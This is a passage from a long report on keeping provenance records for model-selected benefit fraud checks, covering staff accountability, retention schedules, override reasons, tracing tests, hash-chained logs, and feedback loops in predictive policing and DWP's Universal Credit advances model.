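The argument is stronger when one person sees many cases. Suppose a dishonest adviser files 200 of the office's 100,000 claims. At its usual rates, the office would check about 12 of them: 8 because of the model, 2 because of tip-offs and 2 at random. The adviser can already compare those 12 with the other 188. Origin labels would also let the adviser set aside the 4 that had nothing to do with the model, and so see the model's pattern a little more clearly. This drawback is real but modest, and the office can offset it by changing the model from time to time and by keeping its random checks, which no adviser can learn to avoid.

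### A record of the case is also a record of the staff

A year of provenance entries shows how many claims each investigator closes per hour and how often they disagree with the model.

Chappidi and colleagues use the term *accountability capture* for what happens to work when somebody has to record it. They build on the researcher Philip Agre's 1993 observation that computers can't track work as it is. An organisation first has to divide the work into units that a computer can store, and then get people to work in those units. Chappidi and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when the purpose is to hold an organisation to account. If the benefits office adds a box for "checks made", only what fits in the box counts as a check. An investigator who notices over the phone that a claimant is confused, and slows down, has done something useful that the box doesn't record, and may later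 do more of the work that it does record.

They surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in 21 countries:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58, of whom 50 called the changes positive |
| Employees had changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees had pushed back against the record-keeping or tried to evade it | 23 |
| Their organisation had to record things it would rather not | 16 |
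| Possible reuse of the data was a concern | 18 |

Most of the reported changes were welcome. One respondent said that colleagues had become "more careful" with customer details. Others described staff who became less active or depressed. One said that people changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit, which means a false record would pass an inspection.

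These figures count respondents rather than employees, so if 23 people had seen evasion, it could have involved one colleague or a whole department. The respondents came from an online survey platform and had experience in software development, so they may have little in common with caseworkers or nurses. Chappidi and colleagues suspect that the low figure for reuse reflects a lack of awareness more than a lack of risk. That is plausible, but the survey results fit either explanation.

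A manager who needs a performance report may use the provenance records to evaluate investigators. The office should prohibit this in writing before it collects the first entry, with a narrow exception for suspected misconduct. Otherwise investigators will start writing their entries with the manager in mind, and the appeal reviewer will get a worse record.

### When the record becomes evidence against its author

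Suppose an investigator checks a flagged claim, finds nothing and closes it, but a year later the claim turns out to be fraudulent. The file shows that a model flagged the claim and a named person dismissed the flag. A radiologist is in the same position if software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist reads the scan as clear, and the patient later falls ill. Anyone who reviews the case knowing the bad outcome will be tempted to think that the software was right and the person careless.

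The situation is reversed at the benefits office, where staff confirm an error in only 20 of every 100 flagged claims and so close about 3,200 of the 4,000 each year. If 2% of those closures turn out to be mistakes, the office will have 64 files a year in which an investigator seems to have ignored a warning. Nobody will reopen the other 3,136 files, in which the investigator was right.

Fear of being one of the 64 can make staff too cautious. An investigator who expects blame for closing a claim, but none for leaving it open, will ask for one more document, and the claimant will wait longer for the money. Leaving the flag out of the file would protect the investigator but hide it from the next patient or claimant who needs to know about it. It is better to store, beside the flag, how often such flags were right at the time. The field for checks also helps, since "Declared rent matches lease"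 is a much better defence than a blank. The record can also shift attention to the employer, for example by showing that the investigator had forty claims to get through that day.

### What the remedies cost

An office can *store the origin apart from the score*. The case file then contains "selected by a model on 3 March", while the score of 0.87 and the cut-off go into a separate store that few people can open. This keeps colleagues without access from misreading the score, and the office can delete it without losing the origin. However, the office has to maintain the link between the two stores, and every appeal needs an extra lookup. The words "selected by a model" also still carry a stigma, so the label should show the result of the check as soon as there is one.

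*Access by role* is easy to set up but takes a lot of work to maintain. The FSV had nine roles with different rights. This arrangement failed because managers had bundled those roles into general job profiles, and the tax authority could not show that anyone had reviewed them before 2019. The benefits office would have to compare permissions with actual use perhaps twice a year, and investigators would sometimes have to wait for access to a file. The office would also need a log of who viewed which record, which creates more data about staff. Exports need their own limits, such as a fixed set of fields and a deletion date for the copy.

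*Expiry dates* keep an old suspicion from affecting new decisions, but deleting expired entries also destroys evidence. On the day the FSV closed, the tax authority deleted 52% of its entries because they were too old. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could still examine them only because a backup existed. The tax authority handled some related files better. After PwC found old results of the selection rules on shared drives, where staff should not have had access to them, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën had them moved to a closed environment so that researchers could still use them.

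*Sending corrections to everyone who received the flag* requires the office to keep a list of recipients as it shares the flag. If it refers 1,000 model-selected cases a year to the housing department and half turn out to be unfounded, it has to send the department about ten corrections a week. Software can send most of them. The list should also include anyone who heard of the flag by phone. A correction also reminds the recipient that the person was once under suspicion, so it should ask the recipient to delete the old flag and should give only the details needed to do so.

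Pseudonyms such as "investigator 12" make it harder to compare staff casually. The office has to use the same code for the same person throughout a case, or a reviewer can't tell whether two people checked the claim or one person checked it twice. Somebody outside the team should hold the key to the codes, and a reviewer who needs to question investigator 12 has to ask for it. In a team of three, colleagues can soon work out the codes from the holiday calendar, so an office that uses pseudonyms still needs to ban the use of the record for appraisals.

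### How long to keep what

The GDPR allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. But Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Under the postponed timetable, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefits office's model, which probably counts as high-risk.

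The conflict is limited because the six months cover the system's own logs, not every note in the case file, and the Act lets other laws, particularly data protection law, set a different period. The harder problem is that six months is often too short, because people appeal late and a fault in a model may take years to discover.

An office can solve much of this by setting separate limits on how long each part of the record stays visible to staff making new decisions and how long it stays in a locked store for appeals, audits and requests from the person concerned. The FSV had no such separation, so old suspicions stayed visible to everyone with access.

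The periods in this schedule are invented, and a real office would have to fit them to its own appeal deadlines and archive laws:

| Part of the record | Visible to frontline staff | Kept in the locked store |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 94,000 claims nobody opened | Never | 6 months, then only a random 2,000 without names, for 3 years |
| Flag, if the check changed nothing | Until the check ends | 2 years |
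| Flag, if the office stopped or changed a payment | Until the decision is final | 5 years after that |
| Staff codes and what each person checked | While the case is open | As long as the flag |
| Exact times at which staff opened each screen | Never | 6 months |
| List of everyone who received the flag | While the case is open | 3 months longer than the flag |

The office has to keep the list of recipients longer than the flag because it needs the list to ask for the last copies back. An auditor can use the random sample of 2,000 scores to examine whom the model passed over, though a rare combination of details could identify somebody even without a name.

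Suppose the missing lease arrives on 2 April and matches the declared rent. The office resumes the payment, removes the flag from view and leaves the neutral note "lease verified on 2 April", which may spare the claimant the same question next year. The housing department receives a correction. The score, the cut-off and the investigator's notes go into the locked store. The longer retention period applies even though the claim was sound, because the office had stopped a payment and the claimant may still want compensation for a late rent bill. If nobody appeals, the software deletes the record five years after the decision becomes final.

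If all 3,200 unconfirmed flags a year fell under the two-year rule, the locked store would hold 6,400 of them at any time, and frontline staff would see none. If the office never removed the flags, staff could look up refuted suspicions against as many as 22,400 claimants after seven years.

The schedule needs one exception. If model version 3.2 proves faulty, the office must stop deleting the records of everyone that version selected until it has contacted them. The office also needs software to carry out the deletions. The tax authority first told the regulator that its rules required it to destroy FSV entries after seven years, but users could only hide entries, and deleting them required a program that had not yet been built.

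## Keeping the extra work small

Someone has to spend time on every entry in the record, and a few seconds per case can grow into weeks of work over a year. The cost is easy to estimate:

```
hours per year = cases × hand-offs × seconds per entry / 3,600
```

The fictional benefits office checks 6,000 claims a year. If every claim went through all four hand-offs and each entry took 20 seconds, keeping the record would take about 133 hours a year, or nearly four weeks of one person's time. At three minutes per entry, it would take 1,200 hours, most of a full-time job. The real total would be lower because only disputed claims reach the fourth hand-off. The formula also leaves out reading time, which would add up to 67 more hours if each recipient spent ten seconds on the earlier entries.

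The office can't do much about the number of cases or hand-offs, so it has to save on the seconds.

### What software can fill in

| Part of the record | Software can supply | Only a person can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the flag | Model, version, score, cut-off and time | What a caller said in a tip-off by phone |
| Recipient and what they saw | The login and a copy of the screen | Anything they learned outside the system |
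| Checks | Which documents they opened | Whether they compared the documents, and what they found |
| Changes | The old and new values | Why they made the change |
| Status and expiry | A date calculated from the office's rule | A reason for choosing a different date |

The investigator still needs to fill in the last column. An investigator may open the lease without reading it, so software that enters "lease checked" by default will sometimes create a false record. A chatbot could draft a reason from the file in seconds, but it would be a reason somebody might have had for the decision rather than this investigator's own.

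If software supplies the rest, an investigator who finds nothing wrong may need only ten seconds to record the result.

### When agreeing is less work than disagreeing

Many organisations ask for a written reason only when somebody departs from a recommendation. Suppose a model recommends suspending payment on 40 claims. A decision officer needs about five seconds to agree with each recommendation, but three minutes to type a reason for disagreeing. Accepting all 40 recommendations would take just over three minutes, while rejecting them all would take two hours. An officer who is sure that a suspension is wrong will probably still write the reason. One who is unsure has an incentive to agree because it saves time, regardless of the claimant's circumstances.

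This also distorts the office's figures. If officers disagree with 30 of every 100 recommendations but let 10 of those through to avoid the typing, the office will record 80% agreement instead of 70% and overrate its model. If it then retrains the model on these decisions, those 10 suspensions will count as correct examples.

The UK Home Office used such a rule in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should act on next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. They also had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials facing targets and backlogs will approve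 whatever the tool recommends. It gives no acceptance rates, so this risk is plausible but not established.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, includes the department's response. The Home Office said it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation did not start any action by itself, because staff still had to enter the action in the main casework system. The department also said it checked the tool's data and rules every year using random samples.

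The two sides also disagreed about what the tool was for. Privacy International had found references to bail conditions and deportations in the training materials. The Home Office replied that IPIC only recommended which case to prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this and allowed the department to keep the remaining passages secret.

The separate entry in the casework system is a useful safeguard because it gives officials a chance to reconsider. But none of these points explains why only a rejection needed a reason. The yearly check, as the department described it, covers the tool's data and rules, so it could easily miss an official who accepts everything. The screens may have changed since the documents came out in October 2024. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC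 among the tools on trial or in use in the immigration system.

Extra work doesn't always discourage disagreement, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found with the child welfare hotline workers who needed a supervisor's approval for an override.

### The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts

Hospitals have long experience with requiring doctors to give reasons. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with another, software displays an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the doctor, like the investigator, has to respond to a flag that is often unhelpful.

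Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range from 55.4% to 95.7%. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. Having to give a reason doesn't stop doctors from overriding. One likely explanation is that giving a reason takes a click, which is less work than changing the prescription to follow the alert.

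The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are often worthless to a later reader. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh from 2015 to 2017. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, but 37.7% of the time they chose "no overridden reason selected". In another 43% of cases they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own text in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

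More recent data from the United States look similar. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, by Zhao, Schneider and Decker, covers 93,010 alerts that pharmacists at nine Johns Hopkins outpatient pharmacies overrode in the last three months of 2024. The pharmacists had four buttons and pressed the first, "Clinician Reviewed", 89.4% of the time. They added a comment to only 78 of 6,923 overrides of alerts about severe drug interactions.

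An override can be appropriate even when the recorded reason is poor. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the Riyadh overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% to be appropriate. But for newly recorded drug allergies, they approved only 16 of 37. Nearly half of all overrides were recorded with the reason "physician approved override", so a reviewer can't tell which of those were appropriate without going back to the patient's file.

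Some reasons do help. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the reason given for 25.7% of overrides was that the patient had already tolerated the combination, which somebody can check. For a third of overrides, it was a promise to monitor the patient, which is useful only if somebody follows it up. The software could turn such a promise into a reminder. In the benefits office, choosing "will ask for the lease" could create a task with a deadline.

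Free text can also be informative when people have something to explain. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors wrote 98 comments on 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Some disagreed with the recommendation, and others explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible. But an "other" option doesn't reliably produce such comments. In an older study of primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and explained only 18 of those.

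### Four rules for giving reasons

In the benefits office, investigators close 3,200 of the 4,000 claims the model selects each year and confirm an error in 800. The table uses assumed times of three minutes for a written reason and ten seconds for a choice from a short list.

| Who gives a reason | Hours a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only investigators who close a flagged claim, in writing | 160 | Leaving a claim open becomes the easy choice |
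| All investigators, in writing | 200 | Many will paste stock phrases |
| All investigators, in writing, for a random tenth of claims | 20 | Most files contain no written reason |
| All investigators, from a short list | 11 | The true reason may be missing from the list |

The first rule is a particularly bad fit for this office because investigators who reached the usual result would do most of the typing.

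The best choice is probably to require a reason picked from a short list for every claim, and a written reason as well for a random tenth, which would take about 31 hours in total. Every file would then contain a basic reason, and the written ones could be used to check whether the choices from the list can be trusted. This recommendation is based on the time required and the hospital findings, not on a trial. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest more specific buttons, or compulsory text for the most serious alerts only, but they haven't tested either.

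The software should draw the sample after the investigator has locked the decision, and ask for the reason straight away. The chance of selection has to be the same whichever way the investigator decided. If the office sampled half of the disagreements and a tenth of the agreements, disagreeing would take an average of 90 extra seconds and agreeing 18, and the old imbalance would return. Even with a well-drawn sample, people who write their reasons after deciding may make their reasoning look neater than it was.

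The list needs options that somebody could verify, such as "lease matches declared rent", as well as "unknown" and "nothing checked". The office can also give each investigator the options in a different fixed order. If investigators pick the top option most often, whichever it is, they aren't reading the list.

An office may sometimes want one decision to take more work than another. It owes the claimant an explanation when it stops a payment, so a suspension will always take more writing than closing the claim with the payment unchanged. This makes unsure staff more likely to leave the payment alone. That bias is reasonable if a wrong suspension could make somebody lose their home and the office can recover most wrong payments, but the office should choose it deliberately.

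### Do people stop reading a label that is always there?

Medication alerts suggest that people might ignore the labels. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether the reaction was life-threatening (98.5%) or not (98.9%), although an override doesn't prove that nobody read the alert. Reducing the number of alerts may not solve the problem, since the meta-analysis of 16 studies found high override rates even after hospitals had cut alerts considerably.

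An origin label doesn't interrupt anyone, which makes it easier to tolerate but also easier to overlook. In the benefits office, two out of three checked claims would have the label "selected by a model", and most investigators would probably stop noticing it after a few weeks.

The office can store the origin of every case but display the label prominently only where it affects what the reader should do. Two examples are a tip-off in a queue of model-selected claims and the screen where the decision officer writes the letter to the claimant.

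To check whether investigators read the label, the office can ask some of them, just after they close a claim, where it came from. An investigator who always answered "the model" would be right 67% of the time, so the label is working only if investigators do clearly better than that.

### Matching the record to the stakes

An office can decide how much to record in five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of a check. For each, write down the worst likely result of a mistake and how hard it would be to undo.
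2. Let software record everything it can in every case, whatever the stakes.
3. Decide what a person has to add for each outcome, and require more where a mistake would do more harm.
4. Time several members of staff as they complete real cases, and work out the yearly cost.
5. If the cost is too high, remove fields from the low-stakes cases first, starting with any that no reviewer has used.

With invented but plausible numbers, the result for the benefits office could look like this:

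| Outcome of the check | What staff enter | Time per case | Cases a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | One choice from a short list | 10 seconds | 5,000 | 14 |
| No change, drawn for the sample | A written reason as well | 3 more minutes | 500 of the 5,000 | 25 |
| Payment stopped or changed | What they checked and why they decided as they did | 4 minutes | 900 | 60 |
| Payment stopped and suspected fraud referred | The same, plus the evidence for intent and what remains uncertain | 12 minutes | 100 | 20 |

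The total is about 119 hours, which is less than a 20-second entry at every hand-off would take. Two-thirds of that time is spent on the 1,000 cases with the most serious consequences. A case should move to a higher level when its stakes rise, for example when the office learns that the claimant is about to be evicted.

### Signs that the burden is too high

- **Identical text.** The same long sentence appears in hundreds of files. A short factual entry such as "lease matches declared rent" can recur honestly, so it is worth comparing a few of these entries with the leases.
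- **Entries made in bulk.** Forty records from different days all have a completion time between 16:50 and 16:55.
- **Blanks late in a shift.** Staff leave 3% of the fields for checks empty in the morning and 15% in the last hour.
- **One vague option dominates**, or "other" appears without a comment.
- **Overrides fall suddenly** after the office starts to require a reason for them, although the model and the cases haven't changed.
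- **Staff keep their own file of phrases** to paste into the form.

The office should calculate these figures for whole teams, so that they aren't used to rank individuals. Any of the signs could also come from a careless employee or a software fault, but when several appear across a team, the form is the most likely cause. The office can then remove one field for a month and ask the appeal reviewers whether they needed it.

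## Testing the record and using it to correct errors

A record with every field filled in can still mislead the next reader, so an office has to test its records against real cases. It makes sense to look for gaps first, because nobody can check whether a missing entry is true.

### Tracing cases in both directions

The tester should be someone who didn't design the record, and should use only what a reviewer could open. In the fictional benefits office, the tester picks 300 final actions at random, such as suspension letters and closed checks, and traces each back to a model's score, a tip-off or a random draw. The tester then picks 300 flags from the selection system's list and traces each forward to an outcome.

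The tester needs to trace in both directions because a flagged claim that never reached an investigator leaves no letter to trace back from. A trace fails if the tester has to guess, ask a colleague or stop at "unknown", which is a gap in the record even when it is an honest entry.

At ten minutes each, 600 traces would take 100 hours, nearly as long as staff spend writing the records in a year. The office could spread the traces over twelve months, or begin with 50 in each direction and fix the obvious faults before doing the rest to get a precise estimate.

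### How many cases to trace

If a share *p* of all cases has a gap, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a gap rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who finds no gaps in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gap rate is below about 1%. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

```
upper limit on the gap rate ≈ 3 / cases traced     (if no gaps were found)
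```

| Cases traced, no gaps found | Gap rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

If the tester finds one gap in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three gaps it rises to about 2.6%. If the office wants to lose the origin in only 1% of cases over four hand-offs, each hand-off must preserve it in 99.75% of cases. To confirm that a single hand-off meets that standard, the tester would have to trace about 1,200 cases through it without finding a gap.

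The calculation assumes a random sample, which may include few or no claims from rare routes. Suppose 30 of the 6,000 checked claims arrive on paper and all 30 lose the record of their origin. A sample of 300 has roughly a one in five chance of containing none of them. The tester should therefore add a few cases from every route on the map, and leave these extra cases out of the estimate of the overall rate.

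### Comparing the file with somebody else's record

A trail without gaps can still be false. Brandes recommends testing fidelity against records that the decision-maker doesn't write. An office usually has several of these already:

| Entry in the case file | Second record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease requested on 5 March | Log of outgoing letters | Post room |
| Claimant phoned on 9 March | Call log | Telephone company |
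| Investigator compared the lease with the form | Log of opened documents | IT department |
| Model 3.2 selected the claim | Daily selection list | Data team |

A mismatch shows that one of the two records is wrong, but not which. Agreement is weak evidence if both records come from the same source. If the case system fills in the post room's log whenever an investigator ticks "lease requested", the two will match even when nobody posted a letter. The second record may also cover only part of the claim. A log of opened documents can disprove "compared the lease with the form" if nobody opened the lease, but it can't prove that anybody read it.

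The office can also plant test cases. The tester invents 20 claims with known origins, puts them in the ordinary queue and checks the origin recorded in each file at the end. Twenty cases are too few to estimate a gap rate, but because the tester knows each claim's true origin, they show at which hand-off it disappeared or changed. The office has to make sure that no planted claim leads to a payment or a referral.

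### How a hash chain reveals later changes

Someone could also alter a true entry afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a small open-source library that keeps a log of this kind for work done with AI. Each entry names the person, model or program responsible and links to the earlier entries it depends on. The software calculates each entry's hash from its content, its position in the log and the hash of the entry before it. For the rent claim, with invented hashes cut to four characters, the chain could look like this:

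```
1  Model 3.2 selected R-4417, score 0.87   + start  ->  7c1e
2  Investigator 12 requested the lease     + 7c1e   ->  b930
3  Lease not received by 19 March          + b930   ->  4d02
4  Decision officer suspended payment      + 4d02   ->  e85a
```

Suppose somebody later changes the score to 0.78. When the software checks the log, it recalculates every hash, and the first entry no longer produces 7c1e. If the person also replaces the stored hash, the new hash doesn't match the old one recorded in the second entry. Removing an entry from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also breaks the chain.

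Nakrani made 2,000 random changes of these kinds, and the check detected all of them. The design implies this result, so the trial tested whether the check was programmed correctly. The system is also fast enough to use, since recording an entry took about 22 millionths of a second and checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

Nakrani acknowledges that somebody who controls the storage can change the first entry and then recalculate every later hash, which leaves a chain that passes the check. In a simple hash chain, somebody can also cut off the last few entries unnoticed, because no later entry refers to them. Sending the newest hash to an outsider at regular intervals remedies both problems, though AuditWeave doesn't do this yet. If the benefits office emailed the day's final hash, such as "e85a", to the city archive every evening, nobody could rewrite that day's log later without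 producing a different final hash.

A chain also makes it harder to delete old records, because removing an entry breaks it. The office can keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. It can then delete the details when they expire without breaking the chain. If the details are short or predictable, the office must add random characters before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could recover a score by trying every value from 0.00 to 1.00. The office deletes those characters along with the details.

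None of this shows that the log is complete. AuditWeave assumes that people and systems record events honestly. If an investigator phones a colleague about the score and writes nothing down, the chain remains intact. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues on AI agents, which shows that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that it is complete. An outside count can reveal missing entries even when the chain is intact. If the selection system issued 4,000 flags and the log contains 3,940, the tester knows that 60 are missing.

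### New York's layoff checkbox

New York State has tried relying on employers to report automation themselves. They must notify the state before large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. On 3 December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI.

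If the 160 companies were a random sample, the shortcut above would imply that fewer than about 2% of employers tick the box. This is an upper limit on the share that *report* automation, which may be very different from the share that automated the work.

Perhaps automation played no part in these layoffs. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a news digest, mentions the risk to a company's reputation, and also that companies may take years to reorganise around a new technology, which makes its effect on any one layoff hard to trace. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blamed the form. He said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

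Employers do cite AI elsewhere. Giella quotes a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas of 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all cuts. The count for the same months of 2025, which overlap more with the New York filings, was 54,694. These figures make it hard to believe that automation contributed to none of the New York layoffs. We can't get the true number from them, because they also depend on the reasons employers give, and a company with falling sales may prefer to talk about AI. A better test would compare each notice with records made for another purpose, such as software contracts or managers' statements to investors about the same jobs.

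Other states are adding similar duties. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's law, which applies from July 2027, covers layoffs that AI or other automated technology *caused*, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's form requires employers to say only whether technology *contributed*. Causation depends on what would have happened without the technology, so California's employers will find it easier to answer no.

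### What reliable origins make it possible to measure

Once an office can trust its origin labels, it can calculate how often each kind of flag leads to a confirmed error. Suppose the benefits office gets these results in a new year:

| Origin | Checked | Error confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Tip-off | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Random check | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| All together | 6,000 | 950 | 15.8% |

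Only the random checks show how common errors are among all claims. The estimated rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 6.5%, so an earlier result of 4% could easily reflect the same underlying rate. If the origins were lost, the office would have only the last row and might tell its minister that nearly 16,000 of its 100,000 claims contain errors, when the true figure is probably around 5,000.

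The office can also use the separate rates to estimate how many errors it misses. If about 5,000 claims contain errors and staff confirm 950, roughly four in five errors go undetected. The rates help the office decide how to divide its staff, since tip-offs do twice as well as chance and the model does four times as well as chance.

Wrong labels are more misleading than missing ones. Suppose a clerk mislabels 200 model-selected claims as random checks, and 40 of them contain errors. The random group now has 90 errors in 1,200 claims, or 7.5%. The office would overestimate the overall error rate by half and think its model was only 2.7 times as good as random selection at finding errors.

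### How retraining can make a model confirm itself

When an office retrains its model on past checks, the training data depend on where the old model sent staff. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in both the north and south of the city, but the model sends 3,200 checks to the north and 800 to the south. Staff find 160 errors in the north and 40 in the south. If the office trains the next model on these results and treats unchecked claims as correct, the north will seem to have four times as many errors. The new model will then send most checks there again.

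Training only on checked claims avoids the crudest form of this mistake, since 160 of 3,200 and 40 of 800 are both 5%. But the model will still learn little about claims it rarely selects. If a new kind of error appears in the south, few checks will find it.

The best-known analysis of this problem, Lum and Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), applied PredPol, an algorithm that predicts where crimes will happen, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to areas where police had already recorded many drug crimes. It would also have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these extra crimes to the data,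 the algorithm favoured the same areas even more strongly. Because this was a simulation, it shows how the feedback loop can work but does not measure its size in any real police force.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models predictive policing as an urn containing a ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day somebody draws a ball and sends police to the matching neighbourhood. If the police find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, its share of the balls eventually approaches 100%.

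The correction is to count fewer of the crimes found in places that police visit often. If 80% of patrols go north and 20% go south, the system keeps each crime found in the north with a probability of 20% and each one found in the south with a probability of 80%. Multiplying the share of patrols by the probability of keeping a find gives the same result for both areas (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), so the new data reflect how common crime is rather than where the police went.

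Victims' reports of crime don't depend on patrols in the same way, but they are also incomplete. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated a system for Bogotá that used only victims' reports. The system sent too few police to districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes. Tip-offs to a benefits office probably have a similar bias, since some neighbours are more willing to phone than others.

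The benefits office can correct for how it selected claims if it records each claim's chance of being checked. A claim among the model's top 4,000 was certain to be checked, so it counts once in the training data. Any other claim had about a 1% chance of being checked at random, so each one drawn counts about 100 times. The office needs origin labels to calculate these weights. Because the random checks contain only about 50 errors, the heavy weights will make the new model less stable, and the office may need several years of random checks to train it well.

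### The UK's comparison with random cases

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compares a fraud model with random selection in live use. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and staff review the riskiest ones before any money goes out. DWP also sends staff a random control group of requests, mixed in with the others and unlabelled. Staff see no risk rating, and DWP doesn't tell them that a model made the referral.

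DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model was around three times more effective than the control group at identifying risky requests in the year to March 2025. Staff didn't know which requests came from the model, so their opinion of it is unlikely to have affected the result. But a ratio of three is consistent with very different rates of fraud. Staff could have confirmed fraud in 60% of the model's referrals and 20% of the random ones, or in 3% and 1%. In the second case, 97 of every 100 people the model picked out would have done nothing wrong. The harm to them would have been modest, as the median delay for legitimate requests was one day.

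DWP also compared how often the model referred each group with how often staff then rejected the request. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected about the same share of referred requests from both. The model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group and was right about them less often. DWP decided to retrain the model.

The lower success rate for some age groups is the clearer warning, because it means the model referred those claimants for review on weaker evidence. An equal success rate is harder to interpret. The model may be detecting fraud that is more common among those requests, and DWP points out that fraudsters misstate their circumstances. Results from the control group would help, since they don't depend on the model's referrals, but DWP compared success rates only for requests the model had referred.

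The savings have been small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official wrote that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, directly saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025). DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone, worth £0.8 billion. It estimates fraud and error in them at between £0 and £60 million, while a 2020 National Audit Office report put fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* points out that the model accounts for only a small fraction of that fall. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole for it.

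Schofield also wrote that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent. The control group shows that the model performs better than chance, but DWP still infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, shows that the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. Those requests probably include some that the model selected, so the control group could help with retraining as well as evaluation. DWP withheld the model's version and the number of requests it refers from the record. DWP gave MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness in a letter dated 10 July 2026, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

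In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what share were upheld. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's answer, which gave no rates and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, because a review of an advance request is not a fraud investigation, but the MP learned nothing about the model that does refer requests to staff. It would have been harder to answer this way if the MP had asked about the first hand-off, for example how many requests a model sent to staff and how many of those staff rejected.

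The comparison may soon matter to more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff make every decision.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

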